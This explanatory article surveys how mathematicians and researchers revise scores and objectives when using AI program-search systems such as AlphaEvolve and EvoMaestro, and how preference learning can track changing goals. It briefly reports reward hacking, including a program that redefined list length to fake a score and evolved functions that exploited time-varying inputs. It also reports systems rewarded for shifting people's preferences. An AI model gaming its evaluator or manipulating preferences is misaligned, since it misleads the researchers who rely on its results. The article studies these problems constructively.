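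Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and built the interface the participants used. They do not report how often participants changed a score, or why. The study is therefore better evidence that objectives change during a search than it is of how often they change.

To set up an experiment, a participant described the problem in ordinary language, and a language model drafted the starting program and the evaluator. The participant could test both on a small scale before starting a run that might last for days. One participant gave little thought to the first description because it was "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it". Another, studying the connectivity of matrices, refined the setup over a series of short runs before starting longer ones.

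Bäuerle and colleagues call this process intentmaking, which means discovering, framing and refining a problem by interacting with the system. It alternates with sensemaking, which means working out what the results mean. Participants were learning about the mathematics and how AlphaEvolve behaved at the same time, and what they learned about either could lead them to change the score.

### Partial credit for an incomplete answer

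In one exchange, a participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team changed a score without changing the goal. The participant wanted to slice all the edges of a shape using the fewest possible hyperplanes (the equivalent of planes in higher dimensions). The search easily found the obvious solutions, but every later attempt failed, and the score did not show which failures were close.

The participant asked whether a score of 5.1 could stand for six hyperplanes that were nearly five. They suggested counting the sliced edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The team member proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could explore incomplete constructions while still ranking complete ones first.

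The problem resembles one in *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (Soiffer, Itty and colleagues, 2026). A ten-dimensional cube has 5,120 edges, and the best earlier method needed nine hyperplanes to slice them all. One of the group's searches found eight that missed only six edges, then stopped making progress. The table compares three ways to score such constructions, where lower is better. C is invented.

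| Construction | Hyperplanes | Missed edges | Complete only | 0.01 per missed edge | 2 per missed edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 6 | Fail | 8.06 | 20 |
| C | 8 | 500 | Fail | 13 | 1,008 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first score gives B and C the same value. The low penalty separates them but also ranks B above A, so the search might return an incomplete construction. The high penalty ranks both complete constructions first and still shows that B is much closer than C.

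Any penalty above 1 per missed edge preserves the goal exactly. One extra hyperplane can always slice a missed edge, so a repair loses at most one point for each, and the repaired construction always scores better than the incomplete one.

Soiffer and colleagues eventually found a construction like D by adapting an algorithm that a language model had written. The algorithm gave more weight to edges that remained unsliced for many steps. Anyone who read those weights as preferences would conclude that the mathematicians cared more about some edges than others.

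Georgiev and colleagues made a similar change in a problem about touching cylinders. Their search was faster and more successful when the score was based on the distances between the cylinders rather than the number that touched. Language models can also revise scores to help a search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that rewrite reward code based on how the trained policy behaves, and reports that a few simple design choices consistently improved the results.

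### Requirements that nobody had written down

Another participant reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". If an evaluator measures a construction by its length, such a list can contain ten points and give its length as a million. The participant had presumably always wanted a true count, but had no reason to say so until a program reported a false one. The interface includes a language model that checks new evaluators for known loopholes. Participants found it useful, but hacks remained common.

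Bäuerle and colleagues cite two papers by the geometer Gergely Bérczi among the results of their participants' work. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes how the objective changed over about eleven runs. Mathematicians try to remove singularities, points where a geometric shape crosses itself or has a sharp tip, by repeating an operation called a blow-up. They can prove that the process ends if they find a ranking function, which gives each singularity a value that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. In the setting Bérczi studied, the values given by the usual candidates can stay level for a long time or rise.

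In early runs, some programs used information that changed with time, such as a running count of the by-products created at each step. A function that subtracts such a count will fall at every step without measuring the singularity, so Bérczi removed this information from the inputs. Whenever a function passed the tests too easily, Bérczi added harder cases. One function passed all 71 tests, but a counterexample then disproved a conjecture about it, so Bérczi expanded the set to 100 tests and evolved a new function that passed them all.

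Bérczi also loosened the definition of success. The value could now go longer without falling, as long as it fell within a limited number of steps. The purpose was still to show that the process ends. Bérczi writes that revising the tests, inputs and scoring until they matched the mathematical goal took more time than anything else. A second paper by Bérczi, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), lists designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics as part of the mathematician's job.

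Mathematicians may also value a quality that the score omits. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, used AlphaEvolve to find pairs of permutations that made a certain number as large as possible. They could explain the winning program's pattern within a few days, which let them prove a general theorem. They contrast it with a record from an earlier program search that nobody has managed to explain. A score based only on the size of the number would not measure whether a program can be explained. One of the 11 participants also let a search continue to see "whether simpler ones might emerge".

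### Three reasons to favour a different program

Most of the preference-learning methods described so far assume that the researcher has a fixed utility function and that their answers gradually reveal it. But a researcher who is still working out the objective may give contradictory answers without making a mistake.

Load balancer Q has a balance of 0.66 and a speed of 0.90, while R has a balance of 0.60 and a speed of 0.95. A researcher whose weight on balance is 0.3 prefers R, which has a weighted score of 0.845 to Q's 0.828. A week later, the same researcher tells the search to favour Q. The table gives three possible reasons.

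| Reason for favouring Q | What the earlier choice still shows | What the system should change |
|---|---|---|
| Balance now matters more to the researcher | Only what they used to want | The weight on balance, which is now above 0.45 |
| R turns out to need too much memory | The weight on balance is below 0.45 | The list of metrics, which needs memory use |
| Q is a better starting point for new programs | R is still the better program | The search, but not the utility function |

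Only the first two reasons concern what the researcher wants. A model with a fixed utility function would treat the two answers as noisy measurements of a single weight of about 0.45, which is wrong in all three cases.

Confusing the first two reasons can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose the search finds a version of R that uses no more memory than Q. If memory was the only problem, the researcher will prefer this version to Q. A system that had instead given balance more weight would reject it.

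*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) offers a way to handle the second case. Its method, like that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats each hand-written reward as evidence about a fixed true reward. When the designer adds a feature, the method re-estimates the true reward from all the earlier hand-written rewards, with the new feature included. In the example, the choice of R would still count as evidence about speed and balance, and the choice of Q would show that the extra memory lowers utility by at least 0.017.

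The method also handles the hyperplane penalty, at least in principle. It is based on the behaviour that a reward produces, and the original score and the high penalty have the same best constructions. Changing from one to the other would therefore not suggest that the participant had come to accept missed edges.

He and Dragan's system also chooses the situations in which the designer tests the reward, picking those likely to reveal most about the true reward. In a study with 14 robotics experts, simulated cars committed fewer violations, such as collisions, when the system chose the situations this way than when it used random or the most crowded ones. But the method assumes that the true reward stays the same, so it would misread a genuine change in the designer's preferences.

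### Following a moving target

A system can handle changing preferences by continuing to ask questions and giving old answers less weight. If it multiplies the weight of every earlier answer by 0.9 whenever a new one arrives, seven new answers are enough to outweigh all the old ones after a sudden change. Collecting them takes little more than a minute at ten seconds per comparison. However, the combined weight of all the answers never exceeds that of ten fresh ones, so the estimate stays imprecise even if the preference never changes.

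How fast a learner should forget depends on how preferences change. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) distinguishes gradual drift, such as musical taste that varies with the seasons, from an abrupt shift, such as a different person using the same account. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) judges a learner by how well it keeps up with the best option at each moment. *ANACONDA* (2022) investigates whether a learner can do this without knowing in advance how much preferences will change.

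*Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for an evolutionary search to handle a person's earlier rankings of solutions. The search could keep them all, use only those from the latest session, or discard the old ones when it detected a change in preferences. A simulated person ranked five solutions in each of nine sessions and cared about only two of the 4 to 20 objectives. In the third session, the person's interest moved partly or completely to other objectives. Using only the latest session gave the worst results at every level of change, and discarding old rankings after a detected change gave the best final solutions.

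The detection rule triggers only when the new ranking seems to depend on an objective that the search is not currently optimising. It would therefore miss the change if a researcher cared about speed and balance throughout but reversed their relative importance.

The rule is better suited to what Shavarani and colleagues call hidden objectives, which matter to the person but are not part of the search. If an evaluator records memory use without including it in the score, the method could detect that the researcher's rankings depend on it. A quality that nobody measures, such as whether a list's reported length is correct, would remain hidden.

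Both the constant forgetting and the detection rule assume that the researcher already has a preference at any moment. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) instead models people who have a general direction in mind and form specific wishes only when an assistant shows them relevant options. It assumes that they never abandon a wish once they have formed it. Bérczi's changing definition of success suggests that this assumption is too simple. The paper also acknowledges that some people may start with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

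That influence is a problem if the system benefits from it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people's preferences in ways they may not want. For example, a program search that aimed to predict the researcher's choices could show only fast programs until the researcher came to expect speed, which would make the choices easier to predict. The paper compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change, and finds that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

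The right kind of question also depends on how well the researcher knows their goal. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) recommends showing varied options to people who are unsure of their goal, and asking for clarification when the goal is stable but the system may have misunderstood it. Most of the systems it reviews use only one approach.

### Steering the search directly

EvoMaestro, the interface by Liang and colleagues, lets the researcher redirect the search while it runs, without changing how programs are scored. In the interviews that preceded it, one of the eight participants wanted to choose which programs would continue to evolve, to save resources. Another doubted whether merging programs by hand suited an evolutionary method.

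Users can suggest changes, merge programs, ban programs from being used as parents, pause the search, or advance it one program at a time. For each suggestion, the system drafts an instruction that the user can edit or ignore.

When a user selects a program to merge, the system recommends five partners. By default it ranks them, apart from small bonuses, by

0.6 × difference + 0.4 × quality,

with both terms rescaled from 0 to 1. A mediocre program with a very different approach (0.9 for difference, 0.5 for quality) gets 0.74. A strong but similar one (0.4 and 0.9) gets only 0.60.

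In the week-long trial, the suggestion to use the full time limit brought the best score to about 44,500. The co-author then merged the earlier version of that program with one that used a complementary routing method, which raised the best score to 45,000. After more than 200 programs, the best score was 45,800. There was no second run without interventions, so it is impossible to know how much of the gain came from steering.

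The 12 people in the later study used EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve's interface for 25 minutes each. The table gives some of their median ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | ShinkaEvolve's interface | EvoMaestro |
|---|---|---|
| Helps me complete the task | 5 | 7 |
| Helps me find unusual programs | 5 | 7 |
| Helps me compare programs | 5 | 6 |
| Frustration | 4 | 2 |
| Effort | 3.5 | 3.5 |

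Participants judged their own success to be about the same with EvoMaestro as with ShinkaEvolve's interface. The study did not test EvoMaestro's clearer presentation and its controls separately, so either or both may explain the lower frustration. With ShinkaEvolve's interface, participants could only write down how they would have intervened.

### What a ban or a merge reveals

A system could learn from these interventions without asking the researcher anything extra. But many of them reflect where the researcher thinks the search should go next, which may have little to do with which finished program the researcher prefers.

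Suppose program F scores 44 but its descendants have not improved for 20 rounds, while a newer program, G, scores 40 and is improving quickly. The researcher bans F and keeps G, but would still choose F if the search ended that day. If the system recorded the ban as a preference for G, it would wrongly reduce the weight on whatever F does well.

Even the stated reason for a ban can be ambiguous. In the week-long trial, the co-author banned a program because its line had become much more complex for only small gains. The co-author may have disliked complex code or expected that the line would not improve. One participant in the later study liked banning because it stopped the model from wasting tokens on the same strategy, which concerns the resources the search uses.

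A merge is similarly hard to interpret, because a researcher may select a weak program for one good idea. Its advantage over an exemplar is that the system can record some of the alternatives the researcher saw, namely the five partners it recommended. The system would still have to allow for fixed biases in answering, such as a habit of picking the first option on the list.

Written suggestions can be clearer. "Use less memory" is a requirement, but the instruction to keep searching until the time limit is advice on raising the existing score. The score in that trial combined network congestion with the cost of reconfiguring the network, and the instruction doesn't show how the co-author would trade one for the other. If a user accepts the system's draft unchanged, the suggestion may be better evidence about the language model than about the user.

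The interventions from the 12-person study would make poor training data for another reason. The instructions told participants to write a suggestion and start a merge, so they had to intervene even if they were satisfied with the search. The questionnaire then asked which bottleneck or logical flaw had prompted the suggestion, which left participants little room to report a change in what they wanted.

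A system could resolve much of the ambiguity by asking, after each ban, whether the researcher would also reject the program as a final result. If the researcher would accept it, the ban should affect only the choice of parents. Otherwise, the system could ask whether the program breaks a requirement that the score omits or whether the researcher now wants a different trade-off.
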